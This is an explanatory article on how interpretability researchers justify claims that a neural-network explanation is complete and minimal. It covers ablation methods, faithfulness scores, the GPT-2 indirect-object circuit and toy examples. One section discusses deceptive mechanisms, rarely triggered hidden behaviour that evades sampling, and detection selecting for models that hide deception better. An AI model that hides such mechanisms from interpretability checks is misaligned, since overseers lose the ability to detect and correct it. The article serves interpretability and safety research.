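# How to justify claims that an explanation of a neural network is complete and minimal

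## What a claim of completeness or minimality says about a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the inside of a trained neural network to explain what the network does. A typical project picks one behaviour, such as finishing a name that appeared earlier in a text, and explains it by identifying certain parts of the network, a procedure those parts carry out, or properties of the input that the network represents. Researchers often also claim that the explanation is complete, meaning that the network uses nothing else for that behaviour, and minimal, meaning that nothing in the explanation could be removed without loss.

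The demand for such accounts comes from how people make neural networks. Engineers specify how a model learns, but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). They use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what anyone understands of how they do it.

### What a network computes

A neural network is a long calculation that turns numbers into other numbers. Text or an image first becomes a list of numbers, the list passes through a series of layers, and the last layer gives the output, for instance a probability for each possible next word. In the simplest kind of layer, each unit (or neuron) multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function σ:

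h = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs fit the training data. Nobody chooses the weights by hand, so a researcher can read every one of them and still not know why the network gives a particular answer.

Most language models are transformers. They work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and their layers contain two main kinds of part: attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update at layer l as

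hˡ = hˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + fˡ

where h is a running list of numbers for one token, a is what the attention heads add to it and f is what the feed-forward block adds. Because every part adds to the same list, a later part can read what any earlier part wrote, and several parts can write the same thing.

An *activation* is the number, or list of numbers, that a part of the network produces on a given input. A *component* is a part of the network's architecture, such as a neuron, an attention head or a layer. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in the space of activations. Rai and colleagues give "animal", "pet" and "has four legs" as examples for the token "dog". A *circuit* is a subset of components, with their connections, that produces a behaviour. A *dictionary* is a list of feature directions, learned so that a weighted sum of a few of them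 approximates any given activation.

### Parts, algorithms and features

Language models can continue a sequence that occurred earlier in a text, and this behaviour is well studied. Suppose a text mentions "Mr Dursley", which the model splits into "Mr", "D", "urs" and "ley", and later ends with "Mr D". The model predicts "urs". In a toy model, researchers traced this to two attention heads. The first, at the position of "urs", records that the preceding token was "D". The second reads that record when "D" appears again, and raises the probability of "urs".

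A researcher could report this discovery as a set of parts (these two heads), an algorithm (find the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and repeat what came after it) or a list of features (among them "the token before this one was D"). Completeness and minimality mean something different for each kind of report.

| What the explanation lists | Complete if | Minimal if |
|---|---|---|
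| Parts | no component outside the list contributes to the behaviour | dropping any listed component damages the behaviour |
| An algorithm | its steps yield the output on every input in question, and the network's intermediate values match them | every step and every distinction in it affects the behaviour |
| Features | the list has every property of the input that the network uses for the behaviour | no entry is idle or repeats what other entries cover |

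An explanation can pass in one row and fail in another. If a third head did the same job as the second, the algorithm would still be right, but the list of two heads would be incomplete. The list of heads could also be correct even if the description of what they do is wrong.

Two programs can compute the same answers in different ways, so matching outputs is not enough to show that an explanation describes a network's algorithm. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) therefore distinguishes behavioural faithfulness from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful when it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful, over a stated distribution of inputs, to the extent that its intermediate values closely match the model's activations at each layer.

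Researchers use "feature" both for something inside the model, such as a direction, and for the property of the input that it represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends the terms *vehicle* for the first and *content* for the second, both taken from philosophy. A feature list can be complete for contents but not for vehicles, because it could include every property the model represents and still miss one of two directions that represent the same property.

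### Behaviour, inputs, measure and level of detail

The two heads in the Dursley example may be all that the toy model uses to repeat a sequence, but they are certainly not all that it uses to predict text. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, the boundaries of a mechanism depend on what is relevant to the phenomenon under study. A claim of completeness therefore has a definite meaning only for a specified behaviour.

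Whether an explanation is complete depends just as much on which inputs it has to cover. CLIP is an image model that learned to predict which text accompanied a picture on the internet. Suppose an explanation of how CLIP classifies photographs lists only the shapes, colours and textures of objects. It might be complete for ordinary photographs with no writing in them. But researchers found that when they stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the picture as a phone, a case that Kästner and Crook discuss in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024). CLIP has neurons that respond to both pictures and written words. If the inputs include photographs with labels, the explanation is incomplete, although nothing in the network has changed.

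Goodfire, an interpretability company, recently argued that individual neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) responds with a similar worry, asking which prompts and documents that conclusion rested on. The post suggests trying gibberish, patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, "glitch" tokens that cause odd behaviour, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards).

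Whether an explanation counts as complete also depends on the measure. In one of Goodfire's results, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 2.9%. The remaining 8% are therefore close to complete as an account of average performance. But removing a mechanism that acts on one document in a million would barely change an average over ordinary text. The choice of measure can change the conclusion even on a single prompt. Suppose a full model gives "urs" a probability of 0.9, and a proposed circuit alone gives it 0.4, still higher than any other token. The circuit is then complete as measured by accuracy, even though it recovers less than half of the probability that the full model gives "urs".

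Explanations also differ in their level of detail. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow three levels from the vision scientist David Marr: the goal of a computation, the algorithm and representations that achieve it, and the physical implementation. At the lowest level, nothing about a neural network is left to discover, because anyone with access can print out its weights. The printout is complete for every behaviour on every input, but it makes none of them intelligible. Completeness alone is therefore very easy to achieve. Minimality alone is too, because an account that names only one indispensable neuron contains nothing superfluous. The two claims become informative when they are made together about the same explanation.

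Researchers disagree about whether one level is the correct one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat the network's internal computation as a fixed target that explanations match more or less well. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single true decomposition. Biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules without regarding any of these as the real level, and choose between them according to what they want to know. The disagreement matters less here because once a researcher has fixed a level, whether the explanation misses something at that level is a factual question. This is harder to settle when nobody can say what the level is. For example, a dictionary can produce a few coarse features or many fine ones depending on the experimenter's settings, and researchers have no principled basis for preferring either.

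### Why safety work needs completeness

Much useful interpretability work does not require a complete explanation. A researcher can find a mechanism that makes a model deceive its users without understanding the rest of the model. But a claim that the model contains no such mechanism covers the whole model, and one overlooked part can make it false. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the same distinction, saying that interpretability may detect deceptive behaviour but "does not certify a lack thereof". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that methods for monitoring a model's internal representations face a similar problem, because it is difficult to validate that the learned features capture all concerning patterns of reasoning.

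Even a large random sample of inputs can miss a hidden mechanism that is rarely active. If the mechanism switches on for a share q of inputs, the chance that none of n randomly drawn inputs activates it is (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is one in a million and n is 100,000, that chance is about 90%. A deliberately designed trigger might never appear in a random sample.

Kästner and Crook argue that the space of possible inputs is usually too large to test exhaustively, so safety also requires understanding how the whole system is organised. The CLIP case supports part of this argument. Researchers who looked inside found the neurons that explained the apple and the phone, and could then predict what CLIP would do with other labels. But they could not rule out further surprises without grounds for thinking that their picture of the whole network was complete.

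There is also reason to expect the mechanisms a search misses to be worse than a random sample. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that efforts to detect deception may select for systems that are good at hiding it. If developers retrain or discard every model whose deception they can see, any deceptive mechanisms that remain will be ones they couldn't detect with their tools.

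Minimality has a more practical use. A model may have one feature that recognises deception in text and a separate mechanism that causes the model itself to deceive. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* expects that methods may struggle to tell the two apart. An engineer using an explanation that treats them as the same thing could disable the wrong one.

### More detail and all the relevant detail

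Philosophers of science have long debated the same two requirements, mostly for explanations in biology. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver wrote that good explanations in neuroscience describe "all and only" the components, activities and organisational features relevant to the phenomenon (quoted in Baumgartner and Casini, *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, 2025). "All" means completeness and "only" means minimality, and most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as relevant.

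Without that word, completeness would require endless detail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, the dispute arose after Craver judged the classic Hodgkin–Huxley model of the action potential, the electrical pulse of a nerve cell, to be a mere "mechanism sketch". The model included the opening and closing of channels in the cell membrane but did not specify the molecular machinery responsible. Critics answered that leaving out detail can improve an explanation, or at least not make it worse.

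In response, Craver and his colleague Kaplan distinguished more detail from more relevant detail, and tied relevance to a contrast. On their view, which Krickel, de Bruin and Douw set out in *How and when are topological explanations complete mechanistic explanations?* (2023), an explanation answers a question of the form "why P rather than Q?", and researchers should judge its completeness against that question alone. Krickel and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a nerve cell whose pulse always peaks at 30 millivolts and never higher:

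1. Identify the mechanism behind the actual pulse.
2. Identify the mechanisms that would produce a higher peak.
3. Pick from these the one most similar to the actual mechanism.
4. List the differences between those two that all the mechanisms for a higher peak have in common.

The resulting list is the complete answer, even if many other things are true of the cell. It leaves out anything that would have been the same in either case.

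The idea applies fairly directly to networks. "Why 'urs' rather than some other token that can follow 'D'?" and "Why 'urs' rather than a full stop?" are different questions about the same prediction. Answering the second may require explaining what stops the model from ending a sentence halfway through a name, which a complete answer to the first may omit.

Michael Strevens's account of explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, comes closest to a philosophical theory of minimality. It starts with causal premises that entail the event, then removes or weakens them as far as possible without breaking the entailment. For example, an explanation of why a window broke can leave out details that affected only the pattern of the cracks.

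These norms define a complete explanation but don't give researchers a way to recognise one. Baetu (2015) makes this criticism of current accounts in *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations*, and proposes simulations of mathematical models as one way to demonstrate completeness. Neural networks are unusually good subjects for such demonstrations because researchers can set any activation to any value and rerun the network exactly, which no biologist can do with a cell. In particular, they can ablate a component, which means replacing its activation with a value that carries no information about the current input.

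A component can be relevant to a process even if removing it has no visible effect. Baumgartner and Casini give an example from Craver and two co-authors. Either human kidney can regulate the concentration of the blood plasma on its own, so an experimenter who removes one sees no effect, even though both are relevant to the regulation.

### A network with three hidden units

Three hidden units are enough to build a network with the same kind of redundancy, plus one part that does nothing. The input is a single bit x, which is 0 or 1 with equal chance. Each hidden unit copies it:

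h1 = x, h2 = x, h3 = x

The output is 1 when h1 + h2 is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. The sum is 0 when x is 0 and 2 when x is 1, so the output equals x. h3 has no effect on the output, although it holds the same information as h1 and h2.

The behaviour to explain is that the network reproduces x. The two values of x are equally common in the inputs, the measure is accuracy, and the explanation is at the level of individual hidden units. The intact network is 100% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Its entire wiring fits in two lines, so anyone can compare a test's results for h1, h2 and h3 with what the units actually do.

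## Testing necessity and sufficiency by ablation

The named parts of a network are *sufficient* for a behaviour if the behaviour survives when a researcher ablates everything else. They are *necessary* if the behaviour fails when the researcher ablates only them. Chang and Bergen (2025) point out in *Bigram Subnetworks* that a circuit that does one step of a task is necessary but not sufficient, while a circuit that duplicates work done elsewhere is sufficient but not necessary.

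Both experiments help test completeness. If the behaviour fails when only the named parts are running, the list is missing something. If the behaviour survives their removal, other parts must be able to produce it. Researchers can also help test minimality by removing the named parts one at a time. If removing a part does not change the behaviour, that part may be superfluous.

### What to put in place of an activation

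Researchers choose among several replacement values, each of which removes different information. In the table, A(x) is the activation of component A on the current input x.

| Ablation | Replacement for A(x) | Information removed |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | everything, including what is the same on every input |
| Mean | the average of A over a set of inputs | whatever varies within the set |
| Resampling | A(x′), where x′ is a random input from the set | the connection with x |
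| Counterfactual | A(x*), where x* is an edited copy of x | whatever differs between x and x* |
| Optimal | the constant that does least damage | whatever varies with x |

If every prompt in a set calls for a name as the next word, mean ablation and resampling preserve the information that a name comes next, because it is constant across the set. A circuit can therefore pass those tests without including the mechanism that determines that the next word is a name. Under zero ablation, the circuit would have to include that mechanism.

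*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes two ways that replacing an activation can harm a network's performance, called deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the input x, and this is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. Spoofing inserts false information. The new value may make later parts of the network process x as if it were a different input, or it may be inconsistent with the remaining activations and push the network into a state that never occurred in training.

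All the replacements can cause spoofing. The component may never produce zero or its mean value. For example, if a unit is always either 0 or 1, no real input produces its average. Resampling inserts a value that the component does produce, but alongside values computed from a different input, and the combination may never occur naturally.

### The three-unit network under ablation

In the example network, h1, h2 and h3 all copy the input bit x, and the output is 1 when h1 + h2 is at least 1. Suppose an explanation names only h1. To test its sufficiency, the researcher ablates h2 and h3. With h2 set to zero, the sum equals x, so the output is always correct. With h2 set to its mean of ½, the sum is ½ or 1½, so the output is still always correct. Under resampling, h2 becomes an independent random bit. The output is still correct when x is 1, but it is wrong half the time when x is 0, so accuracy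 is 75%.

Lowering the output threshold from 1 to ½ changes nothing on real inputs, because the sum is always 0 or 2. But under mean ablation the sum for x = 0 is ½, which now reaches the threshold, so the output is always 1 and accuracy falls to 50%. Raising the threshold to 1½ also changes nothing on real inputs, but then zero ablation gives 50% accuracy and mean ablation gives 100%.

| Test | Threshold | Zero | Mean | Resampling | Optimal |
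|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only h1 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Keep only h1 | ½ | 100% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Keep only h1 | 1½ | 50% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Ablate only h1 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Ablate only h3 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ablate h1 and h2 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The three versions of the network differ only in how they respond to sums between 0 and 2, which never occur, so they behave identically on every real input. A researcher who used only mean ablation would still call h1 sufficient in one version and useless in another.

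Zero-ablating h1 alone doesn't lower the score, but resampling it lowers the score by 25 points. Both results are correct. The network can do without h1 because h2 holds the same information, but h1 also has a working connection to the output, so a false value in h1 can change the answer.

Optimal ablation gives 100% for h1 at all three thresholds because the experimenter can choose the best constant. More generally, Li and Janson prove that no replacement independent of x can do less damage. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its damage is an average over them and cannot be lower than the damage from the best one. Any extra damage from zero, mean or resampling ablation is therefore spoofing.

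In practice, the replacement value can account for most of the damage that the usual ablation methods measure. Li and Janson ablated attention heads and feed-forward blocks one at a time in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on a task of choosing the right name to end a sentence. For the median component, the damage under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation, 33.0% of the damage under mean ablation and 17.7% of the damage under resampling.

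Optimal ablation measures only the least damage that removing a part can do, so it assigns h1 no importance even though the network uses it. The best constant also depends on which other parts the experimenter has ablated, so each candidate circuit needs its own optimisation.

### The normalised score

An accuracy of 75% means little without knowing what the network achieves when every part is ablated. Researchers therefore often report

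(F(C) − F(empty)) / (F(M) − F(empty))

where F is the chosen measure of performance, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, M is the intact network, and "empty" is the network with everything ablated. A score of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the full network. In the example, h1 alone scores (75 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.5 under resampling. With the threshold at ½, it scores 0 under mean ablation.

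*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) used this score to compare circuits across tasks with different measures. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark based on the same score. In that benchmark, F is the difference between the logit of the correct answer and the logit of the answer to an edited version of the prompt. A logit is the raw score that a model assigns to a possible next token.

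The score can exceed 1 if the ablated parts normally reduce performance, because the circuit then does better than the whole model. Mueller and colleagues argue that researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different goals, finding the parts that help performance and finding every part that affects it. They therefore compute two summaries over circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. One is the average score, where higher is better. The other is the average distance of the score from 1, where 0 is best, which penalises circuits that outperform the model as well as those that fall short.

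The same scale can be used to test necessity. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports a second score with the circuit ablated and everything else intact. This score should be close to 0 if the circuit is necessary.

A baseline that ablates more of the network than the test does can inflate a circuit's score. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) tests a set of feed-forward neurons by ablating the other feed-forward neurons from layer 16 onwards, leaving all attention heads and the earlier layers intact. Its "empty" baseline, however, ablates the attention heads and all the feed-forward neurons. A circuit with no neurons could therefore score above 0, and the intact heads and early layers may account for part of any circuit's score.

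### Components, connections and paths

Ablating a component (a node) changes what every later component receives from it. Ablating a connection (an edge) changes what only one of them receives. In a transformer, the input to a component v is a sum of the outputs of earlier components u, so Hanna and colleagues can mix intact and replaced outputs term by term:

input to v = Σ [ i·z + (1 − i)·z′ ]

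Here z is the output of u in the current run, z′ is its output on the edited prompt, and i is 1 if the circuit includes the connection from u to v and 0 if not. Ablating whole paths from input to output is more specific, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Chang and Bergen instead ablate individual weights, setting all weights outside a chosen subset to zero except for a few types that they always keep. In a model with a billion parameters, 0.17% of the weights were enough to approximate predictions based on the current token alone.

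In the three-unit network, h1 and h2 each feed only the output, so ablating the unit has the same effect as ablating its connection. In a large model the effects can differ greatly. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits in five models of the open Pythia family, on a task that requires repeating a token from earlier in the prompt. They tested a core set of connections both by keeping only those connections and by keeping every outgoing connection of any component that contributed at least one to the set. They describe the second method as standard practice. Accuracy was higher with the second method, by 22 points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. A list of connections can therefore look nearly sufficient because the test also kept connections that are not on it.

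### How far the choice of method moves the score

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared the methods of seven earlier studies of language models and found that no two were the same. The studies differed in what they ablated, what they replaced it with, which token positions they ablated, and whether they ablated the circuit or the rest of the model. The paper then retested three published circuits.

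The best known of these is the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, which completes a sentence about John giving something to Mary. Its discoverers ablated all components outside the circuit with mean values, position by position, and reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference between the two names. This percentage is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's, without subtracting the empty circuit's score. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of components, the median recovery rose well above 100%. Scores were lower with resampling than with mean ablation, and also lower when they ablated at every token position. Some variants scored below 0%.

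Even small details of the method changed the score. It rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean, and also when the experimenters calculated a percentage for each prompt before averaging. The average hid large differences between prompts, a few of which scored tens of thousands of percent.

Another of the circuits recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model reduced accuracy to about 33%, the same as guessing. Resampling the activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport reduced it to 0%, because the replacement activations carried a specific wrong answer. This is an example of spoofing in a real language model, and it shows that even the "empty" baseline depends on the ablation method.

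Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny transformer that researchers had compiled from a known program. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information but resampling preserves it, so the connection belongs to the circuit only under zero ablation. In an earlier study, three circuit-finding algorithms got imperfect scores because they searched with resampling, while the reference circuit they were scored against assumed zero ablation. When the reference circuit assumed the same ablation as the search, all three recovered it perfectly. Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a task can't be identified without specifying the ablation.

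*MIB* has since standardised parts of the procedure by fixing the tasks, the edited prompts and the score, and by using counterfactual ablation for every evaluation. This makes methods comparable, but it also favours circuits found with counterfactual ablation. For one search method on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the average distance from a perfect score was 0.03 when the search used counterfactual ablation, 0.29 with mean ablation and 0.30 with optimal ablation. The advantage disappeared on a model trained to contain a known circuit, where the benchmark could check the connections directly. On that model, the same method scored 0.73 with counterfactual ablation, 0.78 with mean and 0.77 with optimal, where 1 is perfect.

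The results of Makou and colleagues fit this pattern. They found their circuits by resampling, and the circuits' average accuracy under resampling ranged from 42% to 96% across the five models. It ranged from 14% to 68% under mean ablation, and under zero ablation it fell almost to chance in the larger models.

Sometimes the choice of ablation method does not affect the result. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that learns to add one to its answers when given example sums whose answers are all one too high. Removing a group of attention heads made the model return to ordinary addition on every test prompt under zero ablation, mean ablation and a replacement specific to each prompt. This agreement is much stronger evidence than any single score, because all three methods would have to give the same misleading result for the conclusion to be false.

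The normalised score is now common, but researchers have not settled on what value should replace ablated activations. Recent work often uses mean ablation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends it because it yields more complete circuits than patching in activations from other prompts, but concedes that its circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test based on resampling. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) uses mean ablation for its main results and zero ablation only as a check. In that check, one set of heads in a Llama model preserved accuracy well when everything else was zeroed, yet removing the set did much less harm than removing the proposed circuit. The paper attributes this to redundant heads in the model, or to zeroing the others having removed interference.

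### Why a harmless removal does not show irrelevance

Zero-ablating h1 or h3 alone in the example network doesn't reduce accuracy, even though h1 feeds the output and h3 does not. Ablating pairs of units distinguishes them, because accuracy falls to 50% without h1 and h2 but stays at 100% without h1 and h3. Testing every combination is easy with three units but impossible with thousands, since n units have 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets.

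Ablating h1 in this network doesn't change what h2 does, but in a language model, later parts can change their output to compensate for an ablation. Researchers call this *self-repair*. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) observed it in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one increased its contribution to the model's preferred answer. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training and would have been an obvious explanation for such backups.

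Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure the effect by comparing the change in the correct token's logit with the change in what the ablated head adds to it directly:

self-repair = (change in logit) − (change in the head's direct contribution)

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and an ablation test would measure less than half of the head's normal contribution.

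Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families on ordinary text. It was usually partial, and it varied so much between tokens that no simple correction would work. Sometimes it exceeded the ablated head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. In the indirect-object circuit, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair to two heads that normally lower the correct answer's logit.

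Some self-repair comes from normalization rather than from a backup part. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the running list of numbers for each token by a measure of their overall size. Removing a head tends to reduce that size, so the division amplifies whatever remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may account for about 30% of the self-repair of direct contributions. Zero ablation can change the size so much that the correct logit rises, even when the removed head had been raising it.

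A large drop in performance can mislead in the opposite direction, because removing enough of any network will damage it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore compare each ablation with the removal of a random set of the same size and mix of components:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

Across five models and six tasks, circuits of attention heads and feed-forward blocks usually passed this test. But accuracy on a task fell almost as far when Li and Subramani ablated another task's circuit instead. With one circuit-finding method, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit, and with a second method the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits consisted largely of the same feed-forward blocks, which the models needed for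 nearly everything. Li and Subramani used zero ablation, and reached the same conclusions with mean ablation.

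## Faithfulness, completeness and minimality of a circuit

A circuit can reproduce a behaviour on its own and still lack a part that the network uses. It can also contain parts that do nothing. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) proposed three criteria for detecting these faults, which researchers still use.

As in the normalised score, F is the measure of performance, M is the full model and C is the circuit with everything else ablated. K is any set of components from the circuit, and C∖K is the circuit without them.

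- *Faithfulness*: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- *Completeness*: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every K in C.
- *Minimality*: for every component v in C, there is some K in the rest of C for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

To test completeness, a researcher ablates the same set of components, K, in the circuit and in the full model, then compares how much performance drops in each. If the model has a backup component that the circuit lacks, some choice of K will disable the circuit while the model keeps working. To test minimality, the researcher checks whether each component v in the circuit is needed by ablating a set K of other circuit components first, and then v as well. Ablating v alone would change nothing if another component in the circuit did the same job.

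Completeness has to hold for every K, but minimality needs only one K per component. Trying more subsets can therefore only weaken a claim of completeness and strengthen a claim of minimality. The criteria give no thresholds for "small" or "large".

The criteria also overlap. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* points out that the completeness formula becomes the faithfulness formula if K is empty. An unfaithful circuit can therefore never be complete. If K is the whole circuit, the formula compares the model without the circuit to a model with everything ablated, which is the necessity test of the previous section.

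### The criteria on the three-unit network

In the example network, either h1 or h2 is enough for the right output, and h3 has no effect. Suppose F is accuracy in percent and the researcher uses zero ablation. The circuit {h1} is perfectly faithful because it scores 100, the same as the full network. But removing K = {h1} from both leaves the circuit empty, with a score of 50, while the full network still has h2 and scores 100. The incompleteness is therefore 50 points.

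The circuit {h1, h2} has no such gap, because the only unit outside it never affects the output. It also passes the minimality test. Ablating h1 alone does not lower the score, but when K = {h2} is already ablated, ablating h1 as well lowers the score from 100 to 50. If h3 is added, the circuit is still faithful and complete but no longer minimal, because ablating h3 has no effect for any choice of K.

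| Circuit | Distance from the full score | Worst incompleteness | Minimality score of its weakest unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| h1, h3 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| h1, h2 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| h1, h2, h3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four circuits are equally faithful, but only {h1, h2} passes all three criteria. A researcher who looked for the smallest faithful circuit would stop at {h1} and miss half of the mechanism.

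### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues developed the criteria while studying GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The task is to supply the last word of a sentence about two people. In one example, the prompt first mentions Mary and John together on a trip to a store, then names John again as the one giving a drink, and stops where the recipient's name belongs. The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object. The researchers generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The logit difference between the two names averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit on 99.3% of prompts.

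They traced the mechanism backwards from the output. At each step they took one head and replaced what it sent directly to a chosen destination with what it sent on a prompt containing three unrelated names. Heads whose replacement changed the logit difference joined the circuit, and the search continued with whatever fed into them. The result was a circuit of 26 heads:

1. Three duplicate-token heads respond at the second "John" because the name has occurred before. Four induction heads produce a similar signal by another route, with the help of two previous-token heads.
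2. Four S-inhibition heads carry this signal to the end of the prompt, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". (S stands for the subject, John.)
3. Three name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Two negative name movers oppose the name movers by lowering the logit of the correct name. The last eight heads are backups, which the researchers found by accident. To check for copies they had missed, they ablated all three name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the tracing on the ablated model, heads that had barely contributed before were now supplying the name, so the researchers added the eight strongest to the circuit.

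The 26 heads recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference, leaving a gap of 0.46. Wang and colleagues compared this circuit with a naive one that left out 13 of those heads (the backups, the negative heads and a few weaker heads). The naive circuit's logit difference came within 0.1 of the full model's. It was therefore the better explanation by faithfulness alone, although it omitted known parts of the mechanism.

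The completeness test distinguished the full circuit from the naive one, at least at first. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so the researchers ablated random subsets and then whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers. Under these ablations, the full circuit performed similarly to the model, while the naive circuit did much worse.

The researchers then used a greedy search, adding one head at a time to K to maximize incompleteness. For the full circuit, it found subsets with incompleteness scores of up to 3.09, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56. The naive circuit had similarly large scores. One of the full circuit's subsets contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Most of the subsets mixed classes in this way, and the researchers could not tell from them what the circuit was missing. The 26-head circuit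 is therefore incomplete by the researchers' own definition, and testing only random subsets and whole classes would not have shown this.

All 26 heads passed the minimality test, but some only narrowly. Once two of the three duplicate-token heads were ablated, ablating the third lowered the circuit's logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60. Even with a favourable choice of K, ablating either of the two weakest backup heads changed it by only 0.04, about 1% of the full model's score. The formula uses the absolute size of the change, so a head that harms performance can also pass. With one negative head already ablated, ablating the other raised the logit difference from 3.13 to 4.07.

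These results concern only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left every feed-forward block intact, although the model could not do the task when all the blocks after the first were ablated. Even a complete list of heads would therefore omit parts that the task requires.

The explanation also led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by eliminating the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. When the researchers inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead. This supports the proposed algorithm, though Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such prompts without knowing the circuit.

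### Superfluous parts that pass the test

A circuit can meet all three criteria and still contain parts that contribute nothing. Niels and Iván describe a network in which a component A does the whole task. A second component always outputs −1, a third always outputs +1, and the network adds all three outputs together. The constants cancel, so removing both changes nothing. Removing only one shifts the sum and makes the output wrong, so each constant passes the minimality test. The circuit of all three components is faithful, complete and minimal, and so is A alone.

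The same example shows that the result depends on the level of detail. If a researcher treats the two constants as a single component, its minimality score is zero and the larger circuit fails, even though the network is unchanged. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, raise a related problem for any measure of simplicity that counts entities, because it is often unclear what counts as an entity, and a very complex entity adds no more to the total than a trivial one.

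Calling a circuit "incomplete" can also mislead. The circuit of A and −1 fails the completeness test because it isn't faithful, but removing the −1 fixes it. Niels and Iván conclude that a researcher can't tell from a poor completeness score whether to add components or remove some. They also consider it debatable whether a complete circuit must include every backup.

### Four kinds of minimality

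Wang and colleagues' definition is one of several in use. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four others, ordered from weakest to strongest. All four start from a yes-or-no test of whether a circuit is faithful, such as whether its output stays within a fixed distance of the model's.

Their toy network has two input bits, x₁ and x₂, and six components: v1 = x₂, v2 = v3 = x₁, v4 = v5 = x₁ ⊕ x₂, and v6 = 0. The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines all six components with ⊕, and its output is always x₂ because equal values cancel. A circuit is faithful if it outputs x₂ on every input.

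| Kind | Requirement on a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | there is at least one component whose removal breaks it | v1, v6 |
| Locally minimal | removing any single component breaks it | v1, v2, v3 |
| Subset-minimal | removing any set of components breaks it | v2, v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit in the network has fewer components | v1 |

The circuit {v1, v2, v3} has the same weakness as the cancelling constants. Removing v2 or v3 alone breaks it, but removing both does not. Removing a part of any size from the circuit {v2, v4} breaks it, yet this circuit is twice as large as {v1}.

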